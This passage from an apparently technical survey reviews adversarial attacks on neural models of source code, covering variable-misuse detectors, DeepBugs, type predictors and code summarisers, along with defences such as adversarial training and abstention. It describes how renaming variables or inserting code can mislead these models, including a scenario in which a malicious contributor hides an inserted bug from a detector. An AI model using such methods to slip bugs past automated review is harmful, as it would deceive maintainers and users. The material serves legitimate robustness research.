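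code2vec found other uses for a time. *On using distributed representations of source code for the detection of C* (2021), for example, applied the architecture to security vulnerabilities in C programs. Today it is mainly of historical interest. By the time of *How to get better embeddings with code pre-trained models?* (2023), the question had become how best to extract a vector from a pretrained transformer, and all five of the models compared there, including CodeBERT and CodeT5, are of that kind. These models split a rare name into smaller pieces instead of giving it a row of its own, so an attack can't simply pick from a table of a million names. The success rates measured on code2vec therefore don't carry over to them.

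## Finding misused variables and predicting types

code2vec gives one label to a whole method. Bug finders and type predictors have to judge individual places in a program, so a single file can require hundreds of predictions.

### The variable-misuse task

Programmers often copy a line, paste it further down and forget to change one of the variables. If the old variable has a suitable type, the compiler accepts the result. Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi (2017), in *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs*, describe such a mistake in the test code of RavenDB, an open-source database. In outline, it looks like this:

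```csharp
var clazz = Find("Root");
Assert.NotNull(clazz);
var first = Find("RecClass");
Assert.NotNull(clazz);
```

The last line should check `first`. Instead it checks `clazz` a second time, and the test never notices if `first` is missing.

Allamanis and colleagues framed the search for these mistakes as a task called variable misuse. They blank out one use of a variable in a source file, and the model has to choose among all the variables in scope that would compile there and pick the one the programmer used. Training needs no labelled bugs, because the original variable in any existing code serves as the answer. To find bugs, one runs the trained model on every use of a variable and looks for places where its choice differs from the code.

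The dataset consists of 29 C# projects with about 2.9 million lines of code. It excludes slots with only one candidate. The remaining slots have an average of 3.8 wrong candidates, all of the right type.

In later versions of the task, the model isn't told where the possible mistake is. *Learning Graph Structure With A Finite-State Automaton Layer* (2020) uses short Python samples, half of which contain a bug made by swapping in another identifier at random. *What does Transformer learn about source code?* (2022) defines the task as pointing to both the wrong use, if there is one, and an occurrence of the right variable.

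### Passing messages through a program graph

The graph in Allamanis and colleagues' model has a node for every token and every inner node of the syntax tree. It has ten types of edge, including these:

| Edge | What it connects |
|---|---|
| Child | A node of the syntax tree and the nodes below it |
| NextToken | A token and the one after it |
| LastRead | A variable and the places where the program may last have used it |
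| LastWrite | A variable and the places where it may last have received a value |
| ComputedFrom | The variable on the left of an assignment and those on the right |

Every edge also gets a twin in the opposite direction, which makes 20 types in all.

Each node starts with a vector computed from its text and, for a variable, its type. The model splits a name such as `classTypes` into `class` and `types` and averages their vectors. A gated graph neural network (GGNN) then updates all the vectors in rounds. In each round, every node receives a message along each incoming edge. The message is a linear function $f_k$ of the sender's current vector $h^{(u)}$, with separate weights for each edge type $k$. The node adds up its messages and combines the sum with its own vector:

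$$\tilde m^{(v)} = \sum_{u \,\xrightarrow{k}\, v} f_k\big(h^{(u)}\big), \qquad h'^{(v)} = \mathrm{GRU}\big(\tilde m^{(v)},\, h^{(v)}\big)$$

The GRU, or gated recurrent unit, is a small network with gates that control how much of the old vector is kept. Information moves one edge per round and the model runs eight rounds, so a name can influence a prediction only if at most eight edges separate them. Allamanis and colleagues found that fewer rounds gave worse results and more didn't help substantially.

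The slot gets a node of its own, with the edges that don't depend on which variable goes there. Each candidate also gets a node, with the LastRead and LastWrite edges that it would have if it filled the slot. After the last round, the model joins the slot's vector $c$ to each candidate's vector $u_v$ and picks the candidate with the highest score:

$$\hat v = \arg\max_v\; W\,[\,c\,;\,u_v\,]$$

In the RavenDB example, the candidate `first` has a LastWrite edge to the line just above and no earlier check. The code already applies the same check to `clazz` two lines earlier. Programmers often check a variable right after assigning it but rarely check it twice, so the edges alone suggest `first`.

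### Accuracy, and what it means for finding bugs

Allamanis and colleagues compared the GGNN with two models that process tokens in order. The simpler model uses only the tokens around the slot, and the second also uses the tokens around all other uses of each candidate variable.

| Model | Accuracy on projects partly used in training | Accuracy on new projects |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens around the slot | 50.0% | 28.9% |
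| Tokens around every use | 73.7% | 60.2% |
| GGNN | 85.5% | 78.2% |

The model's accuracy depended mostly on the edges. Keeping only the Child and NextToken edges cut accuracy on partly used projects from 85.5% to 55.3%, while disabling all the node labels cut it only to 84.3%. Names therefore matter far less here than for code2vec, at least for a model trained without them.

An accuracy of 85.5% is too low for a tool that raises an alarm whenever the model disagrees with the code. In a correct program with 1,000 slots, it would raise about 145 false alarms. Some would involve two variables that refer to the same object, where either choice is right. Allamanis and colleagues therefore inspected a sample of the 500 places where the model was most confident that the code was wrong. They found three bugs in RavenDB and three in Roslyn, Microsoft's C# compiler, one of which could crash Visual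 Studio. They don't give the sample's size, so we can't tell how many false alarms came with each bug.

### DeepBugs, a detector built on names

*DeepBugs* (Pradel and Sen, 2018) takes nearly the opposite approach, detecting bugs in JavaScript mainly from names. It has three versions, for swapped function arguments, wrong operators (such as `<=` for `<`) and wrong operands.

DeepBugs first learns a vector of 200 numbers for each of the 10,000 most frequent names and literals, using word2vec with the 20 surrounding tokens as context. Rarer names share one vector for "unknown". For a function call, the detector joins the vectors of the function, the object it belongs to, the first two arguments and, where available, the two parameter names in the function's definition. It adds two codes of five numbers to record the types of literal arguments. A network with one hidden layer then computes the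 probability of a bug from these 6 × 200 + 2 × 5 = 1,210 numbers.

Labeled examples of real bugs are scarce, so Pradel and Sen generated artificial ones. For the detector of swapped arguments, they took each call in 100,000 files as a correct example and swapped its first two arguments to get an incorrect one. For the other two detectors, they replaced an operator or an operand at random. The three detectors are between 89% and 95% accurate on such artificial bugs.

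Pradel and Sen also ran the detectors on 50,000 files of unmodified code and inspected the 50 most confident warnings of each:

| Detector | Bugs | Code quality problems | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped arguments | 23 | 0 | 27 |
| Wrong operator | 37 | 7 | 6 |
| Wrong operand | 35 | 0 | 15 |

Of these warnings, 68% were justified, though that rate applies only to the top of the ranking. Most of the false alarms came from correct code with badly chosen names. In one case, the detector flagged code that added a variable called `each` to a width.

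An attacker can exploit this dependence in the other direction, to hide a bug. Here is a call that DeepBugs caught in Angular.js, a web framework:

```javascript
function(delay, fn) { setTimeout(delay, fn); }
```

The built-in `setTimeout` expects the function first and the delay second. Now suppose an attacker exchanges the two names throughout:

```javascript
function(fn, delay) { setTimeout(fn, delay); }
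```

The program runs as before, and the call still passes the delay in the wrong position. But the call now uses the same names as a correct one, so DeepBugs computes the same 1,210 numbers for both, and no classifier can tell them apart. The attacker doesn't need gradients or queries, only two arguments that are local variables. Adversarial training wouldn't help, because the same input would need both labels.

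Other researchers have criticised DeepBugs on different grounds. *Out of Sight, Out of Place* (2020) points out that it considers only the first two arguments and cannot learn from its artificial bugs to tell deliberate swaps from accidental ones. In *Detecting Argument-Swap Bugs Using Context-Enhanced Code Representations* (2026), Das, Aman and colleagues rebuilt DeepBugs for Python as a baseline for their own detector, BugProbe. They found that 89% of the calls in their data went to functions defined in another file, often in an outside library, so DeepBugs would often lack the parameter names.

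BugProbe ignores function definitions and represents each argument by the places where the surrounding code uses it. Its F1 score is about 11.3% higher, in relative terms, than that of DeepBugs. Das and colleagues also collected 55 real argument swaps from the histories of 36 projects to test it further. They aimed for accuracy rather than resistance to deliberate edits. The wider context might reveal an exchange of names like the one above, because an argument's other uses can show what it holds. This would need testing, since much of that context also consists of names.

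### Renaming a variable somewhere else

Yefet and colleagues tried DAMP, the gradient-guided renaming attack from the previous section, on two graph networks trained for variable misuse in C#, a GGNN and GNN-FiLM. GNN-FiLM computes each message from the vectors at both ends of an edge, while a GGNN uses only the sender's.

These versions of the models compute a name's vector from its characters, so DAMP takes the gradient with respect to the characters and can build names that aren't in any vocabulary. In one example, the GGNN correctly fills a slot in a method called `Equals` with the field `DestinationType`. After DAMP renames the local variable `destination` to `scsqbhj` in a different method, the GGNN predicts `SourceType` instead.

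The attack never renames the correct variable or the one it is meant to make the model choose. This restriction makes the task harder than attacking code2vec, where DAMP could rename any local variable or parameter. As before, Yefet and colleagues attacked only examples that the model got right. They compared the attack with a brute-force one that randomly changes the characters in the variable's name and gets the same number of tries.

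| Robustness | GGNN | GNN-FiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, DAMP | 58.0% | 83.6% |
| Untargeted, brute force | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| Targeted, DAMP | 69.0% | 87.6% |
| Targeted, brute force | 97.8% | 96.2% |

In untargeted attacks on the GGNN, random renaming succeeds only about 4% of the time, whereas it changed about two thirds of code2vec's predictions. Using the gradient to choose the new names raises the success rate on the GGNN to 42%.

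Renaming a variable doesn't change how the program behaves, so a successful attack introduces a real bug, as Yefet and colleagues write that it does, only if someone accepts the model's suggestion. But the attack can also hide an existing bug. If a malicious contributor writes `SourceType` where `DestinationType` belongs, a working detector would predict `DestinationType` and flag the mismatch. If a renaming elsewhere makes it predict `SourceType` instead, the prediction matches the code and the bug isn't flagged. The contributor needs one particular wrong prediction, so the relevant success rates are those for targeted attacks, 31.0% against the GGNN and 12.4% against GNN-FiLM. The compiler wouldn't catch the bug either, since every candidate variable has the right type.

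The search was limited to one new name per step, with at most three steps on the GGNN and ten on GNN-FiLM, so these robustness figures are upper limits.

### Explaining the gap with code2vec

The same attack left code2vec with an untargeted robustness of only 6%. Yefet and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference:

- code2vec is a shallow network, while the GGNN has six rounds of message passing and GNN-FiLM has ten.
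- code2vec chooses among about 200,000 method names, and the graph networks among two to five variables.
- code2vec has about 350 million parameters, against 1.6 million and 11.5 million for the graph networks, which may make its loss more irregular and easier to exploit.

They tested none of these. A test would have to change one factor at a time, for example by training a shallow and a deep model on the same task. But the models differ in all three respects, and also in programming language, how they represent names and which variables the attacker may rename.

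The targeted results give some support to the explanation based on the number of labels. DAMP's mean targeted success rate was 38.5% on code2vec, not far above the 31.0% on the GGNN. Most of the gap between the two models therefore appears only when any wrong answer counts, including a near-synonym of the correct name. However, the two rates aren't strictly comparable, because steering a model towards one name out of 200,000 is a different problem from steering it towards one variable out of five.

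GNN-FiLM resists attacks better than the GGNN. Yefet and colleagues suggest this is because its messages depend on both ends of an edge, so corrupting one end may do less damage. They also suspect that GNN-FiLM relies more on the program's structure and the GGNN more on names, but they left this for future work. They found no significant evidence that adversarial examples made for one network work on the other.

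Allamanis and colleagues' experiment with disabled labels suggests that the GGNN's weakness is avoidable. Their model lost only 1.2 points of accuracy without labels, yet renaming one unrelated variable misled the attacked GGNN in 42% of cases. A network can evidently learn to rely on names that it hardly needs. Retraining without names would block every renaming attack and might reduce accuracy very little on this task, whereas code2vec loses about 10 points of F1. But the attacked GGNN was a different version from the one Allamanis and colleagues tested, and Yefet and colleagues tried their defences only on code2vec.

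### Type prediction and a wider set of edits

JavaScript programmers don't declare the types of their variables, so an editor has to infer the types in order to show them. Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, studied neural networks that predict types for JavaScript and TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with optional type declarations. They chose the task partly because an editor queries the model again after every change to the code, so the model's predictions should be stable.

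Their models predict a type for every variable, constant and intermediate expression. The nine possible labels are string, number, boolean, void, four simple function types and "other". The TypeScript compiler supplied the correct types for 3,000 programs. A third of these programs were for testing and contained 121,153 test positions.

One of their examples is a function that extracts the red component of a colour:

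```javascript
(hex, radix) => {
    v = parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix);
    red = v >> 16;
}
```

Renaming `hex` to `color` makes the model predict that the parameter is a number (it is a string) and that `substring` returns a boolean.

Bielik and Vechev require only that an edit leave the correct type unchanged, so the edited program can behave differently from the original. For example, they may change 2 to 7, replace `true` with `false` or add a parameter to a function. Their other edits include renaming variables and object fields, adding expressions without side effects and wrapping an expression in a conditional that gives the same value either way.

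For each position they tried 1,000 random combinations of renamings and substitutions, and another 300 that also changed the program's structure. The position counts as robust only if the model isn't wrong on any of them. This search is much longer than DAMP's and makes many edits at once, but it doesn't use gradients to choose them, so a guided search might well find more errors.

### Adversarial training and the option to abstain

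Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss of each training example with the worst loss that the allowed edits can cause. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\; \max_{\delta\subseteq\Delta(x)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big),$$

where $x$ is a program together with a position in it, $y$ is the correct type and $\delta$ is a sequence of allowed edits. Finding the true maximum would take far too long, so training explores 20 random variants of each example.

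Some types are impossible to determine from the code at hand. Bielik and Vechev argue that forcing a model to guess them makes robustness harder to learn, and so they add a tenth label, "abstain". They took the loss function for this from earlier work:

$$\ell = -\log\big(o\,p_y + p_{\text{abstain}}\big)$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct type, and $o$ sets the reward for answering. If $o$ is 1, the model can bring the loss down to zero by always abstaining. With a larger $o$, a correct answer gives a lower loss than abstaining, and a wrong answer still gives a higher one. Moving probability from "abstain" to a type lowers the expected loss only if that type is correct with a probability above $1/o$. This threshold is 11% at $o = 9$ and 80% at $o = 1.25$. Training starts with $o$ equal to the number of labels and gradually lowers it towards 1, so the model learns to predict types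 before it learns when to abstain.

After training, a threshold $h$ fixes how cautious the model is. It answers only if $1 - p_{\text{abstain}} \ge h$. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 positions:

| Threshold | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 870 | 130 | 87.0% |
| 0.5 | 850 | 789 | 61 | 92.8% |
| 0.7 | 600 | 584 | 16 | 97.3% |
| 0.9 | 300 | 299 | 1 | 99.7% |

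Going from the lowest threshold to the highest removes 129 wrong answers, but it also withholds 571 correct ones.

### Removing irrelevant parts of the program

When a model takes the whole program as input, an attacker has hundreds of places to edit, most of them irrelevant to any given prediction. For example, a model can predict that `parseInt` returns a number from just the function's name and the fact that it takes two arguments.

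Bielik and Vechev represent programs as graphs, much as Allamanis and colleagues do, and delete as many edges as they can without making the model's loss noticeably worse. A node that no longer has a path to the predicted position can't affect the prediction, whatever name the attacker puts there. The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each node's vector. Nodes with large gradients are relevant to the prediction.
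2. Find the cheapest set of edges that still connects every relevant node to the predicted position. This is a network-flow problem, and a standard solver takes less than a second.
3. Delete all other edges, train the model adversarially on the smaller graphs, and repeat until the graphs stop shrinking.

The method keeps or deletes whole classes of edges. Edges are in the same class if they have the same type and connect the same kinds of syntax node, such as a function call and an identifier inside it. Classes don't depend on names, so renaming a variable can't bring back a deleted edge, but changing the structure of the code might.

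Finally, the method trains several models in sequence. The first predicts types only where it is confident, and the method adds those predictions to the program as annotations. The next model trains on the remaining positions and can use the annotations. For example, once one model predicts that `parseInt` returns a number, a later one can predict that `v` is a number too. Training takes longer because each model can be trained only after the previous one has finished.

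### Results with and without the defences

Bielik and Vechev define robustness as a share of all positions, including those the model gets wrong without any edit. For a model that always answers, this is the accuracy under attack. They test two sequence models (an LSTM and DeepTyper) and three graph networks (a GCN, a GGNN and GNT, which is a graph version of the transformer).

| Model | Standard training: clean / under attack | Adversarial training: clean / under attack | All measures: clean / under attack |
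|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2% / 44.9% | 87.5% / 51.9% | not applicable |
| DeepTyper | 88.4% / 52.4% | 87.1% / 55.1% | not applicable |
| GCN | 82.6% / 49.1% | 81.9% / 49.3% | not reported |
| GNT | 89.3% / 47.4% | 88.3% / 50.0% | 86.6% / 62.3% |
| GGNN | 86.7% / 52.1% | 86.1% / 57.9% | 87.7% / 67.0% |

According to the paper, some edit can overturn a correct prediction at up to half of all positions. The table gives between 34% and 43%, since some of the predictions that are wrong under attack were already wrong before any edit. Robustness in the usual sense is the accuracy under attack divided by the clean accuracy. For the GGNN, this is about 60% with standard training, 67% with adversarial training and 76% with all measures.

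Adversarial training alone adds between 0.2 and 7 points of accuracy under attack. The full method adds another 9 points for the GGNN and 12 for GNT, and also raises the GGNN's clean accuracy by a point over standard training. But there are no results for adversarial training with only the option to abstain, or with only the smaller graphs. The extra gain could come mostly from one of these, or from training several models in sequence, so the experiments don't support the claim that each part contributes.

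### The price of abstaining

The figures in the last column are for models that must eventually make a prediction at every position. Bielik and Vechev also trained versions that aim for 100% accuracy and can abstain. These reached a robustness of 99.98% for GNT and 99.01% for the GGNN, but they abstained at about 70% of positions.

Abstaining counts as robust under this definition, so a model that never answered would score 100%. A more useful figure for a developer is how often the model gives the correct type under every edit tried. The cautious GGNN is correct on 30.6% of the unedited positions and stays correct on 75.5% of those, or about 23% of all positions. The undefended GGNN reaches 52.1%, despite its much lower robustness score. For GNT, the figures are 26% for the cautious model and 47.4% for the undefended one.

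In nearly all the other cases where the cautious GGNN was originally correct, some edit makes it abstain, though none makes it give a wrong type. Abstaining is a nuisance in a type predictor, but in a bug detector it would be enough for an attacker to hide a bug.

Abstaining also loses many correct answers on ordinary code. The standard GGNN is correct at 86.7% of positions, while the cautious one answers at only about 31%. Even if the standard model were correct at all of that 31%, its remaining correct answers would cover about 56% of all positions, which is at least four out of five of those where the cautious model abstains.

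The types that the model still predicts when it can abstain may also be the least needed. In Bielik and Vechev's example with the colour function, the confident model predicts types for the constants 1 and 16, the results of `substring` and `parseInt`, and `v`, but abstains on the parameters `hex` and `radix`. The type of 16 is obvious without a neural network, whereas a reader of undocumented JavaScript would most like to know the parameter types. The version that always answers is probably the better tool for that reader, even though an edit can still make it predict the wrong type.

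A type checker can catch some of these errors without the model abstaining. TypeWriter, a later type predictor for Python listed by Das and colleagues, combines a neural model with a step that validates the predicted types. In the `color` example, such a check would reject the wrong type predicted for the parameter, because numbers have no `substring` method. It wouldn't catch a wrong type that fits the rest of the code.

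## Summarising code: attackers who combine several edits

code2vec picks a method name from a fixed list, and a type predictor picks one of nine types. A summariser writes its answer one word at a time. The answer can be an English sentence, or just a method name split into words, such as `index`, `of`, `target`. Most of the experiments below use method names.

The models in these experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since a developer who wants a code summary today would ask a large language model. But the experiments include an unusually direct test of whether training against one attack helps a model resist another.

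### Two models that write names

Both models consist of an encoder and a decoder. In the simpler one, known as seq2seq, the encoder is a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM goes through a sequence one token at a time and updates a running vector at each step, and the bidirectional version makes one pass in each direction. The decoder then produces the words of the name in order. Each word depends on the program $x$ and on the words already written:

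$$q(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} q(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,x)$$

The decoder can therefore put together a name that never occurred in training, which code2vec can't do. But a wrong word early in the name also affects the words after it.

The other model, code2seq (2018), comes largely from the researchers who built code2vec. It uses the same paths through the syntax tree but runs a bidirectional LSTM over each path's nodes, whereas code2vec stores one vector for each complete path. It also splits names into parts, so `compareAppIds` becomes `compare`, `app` and `ids`, and adds up the vectors of the first five parts. For each word of the output, the decoder uses attention to weight the paths.

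### Single edits without an attacker

In *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) measured how often small edits that were not chosen to cause errors change the predicted method name. They trained code2vec, code2seq and a GGNN with a decoder on three Java datasets, which have 9 projects, 800 projects and 9,000 projects for training. On the largest dataset, code2seq reached an F1 of 59.2%, the GGNN 55.2% and code2vec 37.7%. They then applied six kinds of edit to the test methods, one place at a time, which produced 2.8 million edited methods. Renamed variables got neutral names such as `var0`.

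The table gives the share of edited methods whose predicted name changed, averaged over the three datasets.

| Edit | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | 44.9% | 48.5% | 33.4% |
| Invert a boolean variable and its uses | 49.2% | 49.0% | 32.5% |
| Exchange for-loop and while-loop | 52.3% | 44.0% | 33.2% |
| Turn `switch` into `if` | 38.4% | 32.8% | 44.8% |
| Swap two independent statements | 65.4% | 43.3% | 29.0% |
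| Add an unused string | 33.8% | 39.2% | 38.5% |

code2vec is most sensitive to swapped statements. Swapping them reverses the paths that connect them, and code2vec looks up a reversed path in a different row of its table. code2seq processes every path in both directions, which Rabin and colleagues suggest makes it less sensitive to order.

These rates include changes from one wrong name to another, and all three models were wrong on most methods before the edits. The edits turned about 23% of code2vec's originally correct predictions wrong, 20% of code2seq's and less than 5% of the GGNN's.

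The GGNN looks much worse if we compare F1 scores. On the largest dataset, its F1 was 55.2% on the original methods and 27.9% on the edited ones, while code2seq's fell from 59.2% to 46.3%. The edits may be responsible for only part of these drops, because the edited set contains a larger share of long methods, which are harder to name. A method with ten variables, for example, appears once in the original set and at least ten times in the edited one.

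Rabin and Alipour (2020), in *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, break down the results for code2seq on the largest dataset. The share of correct predictions that became wrong works out at between 9% for rewriting a `switch` and 24% for renaming a variable. A seventh edit, wrapping code in a try-catch statement, made 12% of the correct predictions wrong. They note that this edit changes how the program handles errors, so it doesn't fully preserve behaviour.

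Applying an edit everywhere in a method at once changed more of code2vec's and code2seq's predictions than applying it in one place. This suggests that an attacker who can combine edits will do more damage.

### The k-adversary

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, define a k-adversary as an attacker who applies a chain of $k$ edits to a program. They use eight kinds of edit:

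- rename a local variable, a parameter or a field (three separate edits)
- add a block of dead code
- add a print statement
- wrap the whole method in a try-catch statement that passes the exception on
- replace `true` or `false` with an equivalent comparison
- unroll a while-loop by one step

They count the print statement as semantics-preserving, although it adds a line to the program's output. In one of their examples, code2seq correctly names a method `indexOfTarget`, but predicts `search` when the method also prints log messages.

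The k-adversary searches for the chain of edits, and the names and strings they insert, that maximises the loss on the correct name. Training adjusts the weights to keep this worst-case loss low, which is the same min-max objective that Bielik and Vechev use for type prediction. Unlike theirs, this attack can insert whole statements and uses gradients to choose the names.

The worst chain is far too expensive to find exactly. With eight kinds of edit there are 32,768 chains of length five, and every name or string in a chain can be any of thousands of tokens. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore split the search in two. They first apply a chain of edits and leave the names and strings blank. The result is a program with holes, called a sketch. Here is a sketch of the function that adds up prices, after adding a print statement and renaming `sum`:

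```java
int total(int[] prices) {
    System.out.println("HOLE1");
    int HOLE2 = 0;
    for (int p : prices) HOLE2 += p;
    return HOLE2;
}
```

They then use gradients to fill the holes, following the one-hot method from DAMP. Each hole starts with a placeholder token, and different holes must get different tokens. The experiments use a vocabulary of 15,000 tokens, so the sketch above has about 225 million possible fillings, and a single gradient computation is enough to choose one. The choice is approximate because the attack takes one step and doesn't revise it.

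Ramakrishnan and colleagues take further shortcuts in training. They train only against single edits, which means just eight sketches per program, and generate all the sketches in advance. They refill the holes once per pass through the training data, or every second pass for code2seq. In each batch, they use the kind of edit that is worst for the batch as a whole instead of the worst one for each program. The final loss weights the original programs by 0.4 and the edited ones by 0.6.

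### F1 with and without adversarial training

The experiments use two Java and two Python datasets, each cut down to 150,000 training methods and 20,000 test methods. Data augmentation, the simpler alternative to adversarial training, adds one randomly edited copy of every training program. Each table cell gives three F1 scores, for unedited code, one edit and five edits.

| Model and training | java-small | CodeSearchNet Java | CodeSearchNet Python | Py150k |
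|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, ordinary | 37.8 / 23.3 / 11.5 | 32.3 / 17.2 / 9.8 | 28.9 / 16.2 / 10.4 | 34.3 / 22.0 / 16.5 |
| seq2seq, augmentation | 38.8 / 27.8 / 23.5 | 32.6 / 21.4 / 15.6 | 29.8 / 20.9 / 14.4 | 33.7 / 24.0 / 19.1 |
| seq2seq, adversarial | 40.7 / 32.0 / 26.3 | 37.8 / 32.8 / 29.7 | 36.2 / 32.2 / 29.4 | 41.8 / 37.1 / 33.4 |
| code2seq, ordinary | 41.4 / 24.6 / 15.5 | 39.2 / 19.6 / 12.1 | 37.4 / 21.0 / 15.6 | 39.7 / 23.7 / 18.2 |
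| code2seq, augmentation | 42.3 / 23.4 / 14.5 | 39.4 / 19.7 / 11.8 | 36.8 / 20.8 / 15.8 | 39.7 / 24.4 / 17.8 |
| code2seq, adversarial | 43.6 / 31.6 / 27.3 | 40.6 / 27.5 / 22.0 | 37.3 / 23.8 / 20.6 | 40.2 / 29.5 / 25.1 |

After ordinary training, one edit lowers the models' F1 by between 36% and 50%, and five edits lower it by between about 50% and 70%. The most damaging edits are mostly those that insert new code. On java-small, inserting a print statement lowers code2seq's F1 by 10.2 points if the string is chosen by gradient and by 3.8 points if it is random. Renaming a local variable lowers F1 by only 2.5 points with a chosen name and not at all with a random one.

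On the CodeSearchNet Java data, adversarial training raises seq2seq's F1 under five edits from 9.8 to 29.7. Part of that gain reflects better summarisation in general, since F1 on unedited code also rises, from 32.3 to 37.8. Even so, the adversarially trained model keeps 79% of its F1 under attack, compared with 30% for the ordinary model.

Much of the benefit doesn't depend on the gradient. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also trained models on edits whose holes they filled at random. On the same data, seq2seq trained this way reached 25.1 under five edits, achieving more than three quarters of the improvement from gradient-based training.

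code2seq gains less, especially on Python, and data augmentation hardly helps it at all. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect that its paths are to blame, because a single edit can alter many of them at once.

### Choosing where to edit

The k-adversary chooses names by gradient but leaves the location to chance. When it renames a local variable, for example, it picks the variable at random. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, optimise both choices. They call the places that an attacker may edit sites. Their example is a short Python function:

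```python
def foo():
    b = 0
    r = b + 5
```

It has five sites, namely the two variables and three positions where a print statement could go. The following version uses two of them and changes the predicted name from `foo` to `delete`:

```python
def foo():
    world = 0
    r = world + 5
    print("set")
```

There are ten ways to pick two of the five sites. With 15,000 possible tokens at each site, that makes more than two billion edited programs, even for a function this small.

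To search this space, Srikant and colleagues write the edited program as a formula. The vector $z$ has an entry for every token position, which is 1 if the attacker edits that position and 0 otherwise. For each position, $u$ holds a one-hot vector for the token that would go there. The edited program is

$$P' = (1 - z)\cdot P + z\cdot u,$$

and the attacker may use at most $k$ sites. All occurrences of a variable count as one site, so they change together.

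The formula has no useful gradient because its entries can only be 0 or 1. Srikant and colleagues let them take any value in between, so a site can be 70% selected, for example, and its new token can be a mixture of `world` and `set`. Such a program doesn't exist, but the model can process the mixed vectors, and the loss has a gradient with respect to both $z$ and $u$. After each gradient step, the attack moves the values back to the nearest ones that respect the limits. At the end, it treats the values as probabilities and draws a real program from them.

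Optimising $z$ and $u$ together often gets stuck in a poor solution. Srikant and colleagues do better by alternating between improving the sites with the tokens fixed and improving the tokens with the sites fixed. Each round takes about twice as much computation, but the search needs fewer rounds. They also smooth the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the input, to make the gradient less erratic.

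Their best attack on seq2seq does 52% better than that of Ramakrishnan and colleagues. This gain is relative, so a success rate of 30% would rise to about 46%. Choosing well where to edit helps on its own. In one example, giving the k-adversary's name `virtualname` to a randomly chosen variable has no effect, but the model is misled when the attack gives that name to a different variable. Training on the stronger attack also made models more robust than training on the old one.

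### STRATA: names chosen by frequency

An attack on code2seq can also work without gradients. *STRATA* (Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly, 2021) examines the length of each token's vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Rare tokens have short vectors because training seldom updates them, while frequent tokens have long ones, except for the most frequent, which occur everywhere and so carry little information.

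Since code2seq adds up the vectors of a name's parts, an attacker can make the sum longer by repeating a part. Repeating one token five times gives exactly five times its length:

$$\lVert v+v+v+v+v\rVert = 5\,\lVert v\rVert$$

Five different tokens usually give less, because their vectors point in different directions. STRATA therefore picks one local variable at random and renames it to something like `missionMissionMissionMissionMission`. An attacker with the weights can take the token from those with the longest vectors. An attacker without them can use tokens that are frequent in the training data. F1 fell as follows:

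| code2seq trained on | No edit | Any token, repeated | Long vector, repeated | Frequent token, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| java-small | 36.9 | 31.0 | 21.4 | 23.1 |
| java-large | 60.8 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 38.8 |
| Python150k | 31.3 | 20.9 | 15.3 | 17.2 |

The repetition is essential. On java-large, using a long-vector token only once lowers F1 to 54.2, no better for the attacker than the 53.6 reached with a token drawn from the whole vocabulary.

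Springer and colleagues also tried to force a chosen word into the predicted name by repeating that word. This worked in 37% of cases on java-large for words with long vectors, compared with 4% for words in general. Success rates ranged from 86% for `tournament` to 16% for `ixor`.

The attacker doesn't need the target's training data. Tokens selected with a model trained on java-small lowered the java-large model's F1 to 37.3, almost as far as tokens selected with the java-large model itself. The attack also generates 20,000 examples in seconds on a machine where the gradient attack of Ramakrishnan and colleagues took hours.

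The attack, however, depends on how code2seq builds its vectors. Springer and colleagues found the same relation between a token's frequency and the length of its vector in a bidirectional LSTM, but there the selected tokens were no more effective than random ones. They suspect that code2seq is vulnerable because it adds up the vectors for the parts of a name. The names are also conspicuous enough that a reviewer or a simple check for repeated words would catch them.

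### Longer chains and unfamiliar names

Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that models trained against single edits were also fairly robust to attacks that combined five. They conclude that training against a weak attacker can protect against a stronger one.

Their five-edit attacker is not as strong as it could be, however. Trying all 32,768 chains would have taken too long, so they drew ten at random for each test and used the worst. For the adversarially trained seq2seq model on CodeSearchNet Java, they also checked what happens with more:

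| Chains tried | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 29.7 | 28.5 | 27.9 | 27.6 | 27.4 |

They take the flattening curve as a sign that ten chains are enough, but even 50 chains are only 0.15% of the total, and a random sample of that size could easily miss a few that lower F1 much more. A search that builds on the most damaging chains found so far, or that also chooses the sites as Srikant and colleagues do, could push F1 lower. The experiments also stop at five edits.

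All five edits come from the eight kinds used in training, so these results don't show how well the models would perform against a new kind. One could test this by leaving one kind of edit out of training and then attacking with it, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues don't report such a test.

Springer and colleagues took a code2seq model trained against gradient-based edits and attacked it with both gradient-based edits and STRATA.

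| code2seq on java-small | No edit | Gradient attack | STRATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.3 | 24.3 | 21.2 |
| Adversarial training | 36.7 | 34.2 | 24.0 |

Adversarial training removed most of the damage from the gradient attack but very little from STRATA. STRATA only renames a local variable, one of the eight edits that Ramakrishnan and colleagues train against, so the protection didn't carry over even to a different way of choosing the name. One likely reason is that their training fills each hole with a single token, so the model was never trained on vectors five times as long. Adding STRATA's names to the training data might well fix this weakness, but another method of choosing names could expose a new one.

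### CodeAttack: finding weak tokens by queries

*CodeAttack* targets pretrained transformers that write summaries in English. Jha and Reddy (2023), in *CodeAttack*, assume a black-box attacker who can see the model's output scores. The attack hides one token $x_i$ at a time and measures how much the scores $o_t$ of the output words fall:

$$I_i = \sum_t o_t - \sum_t o'_t$$

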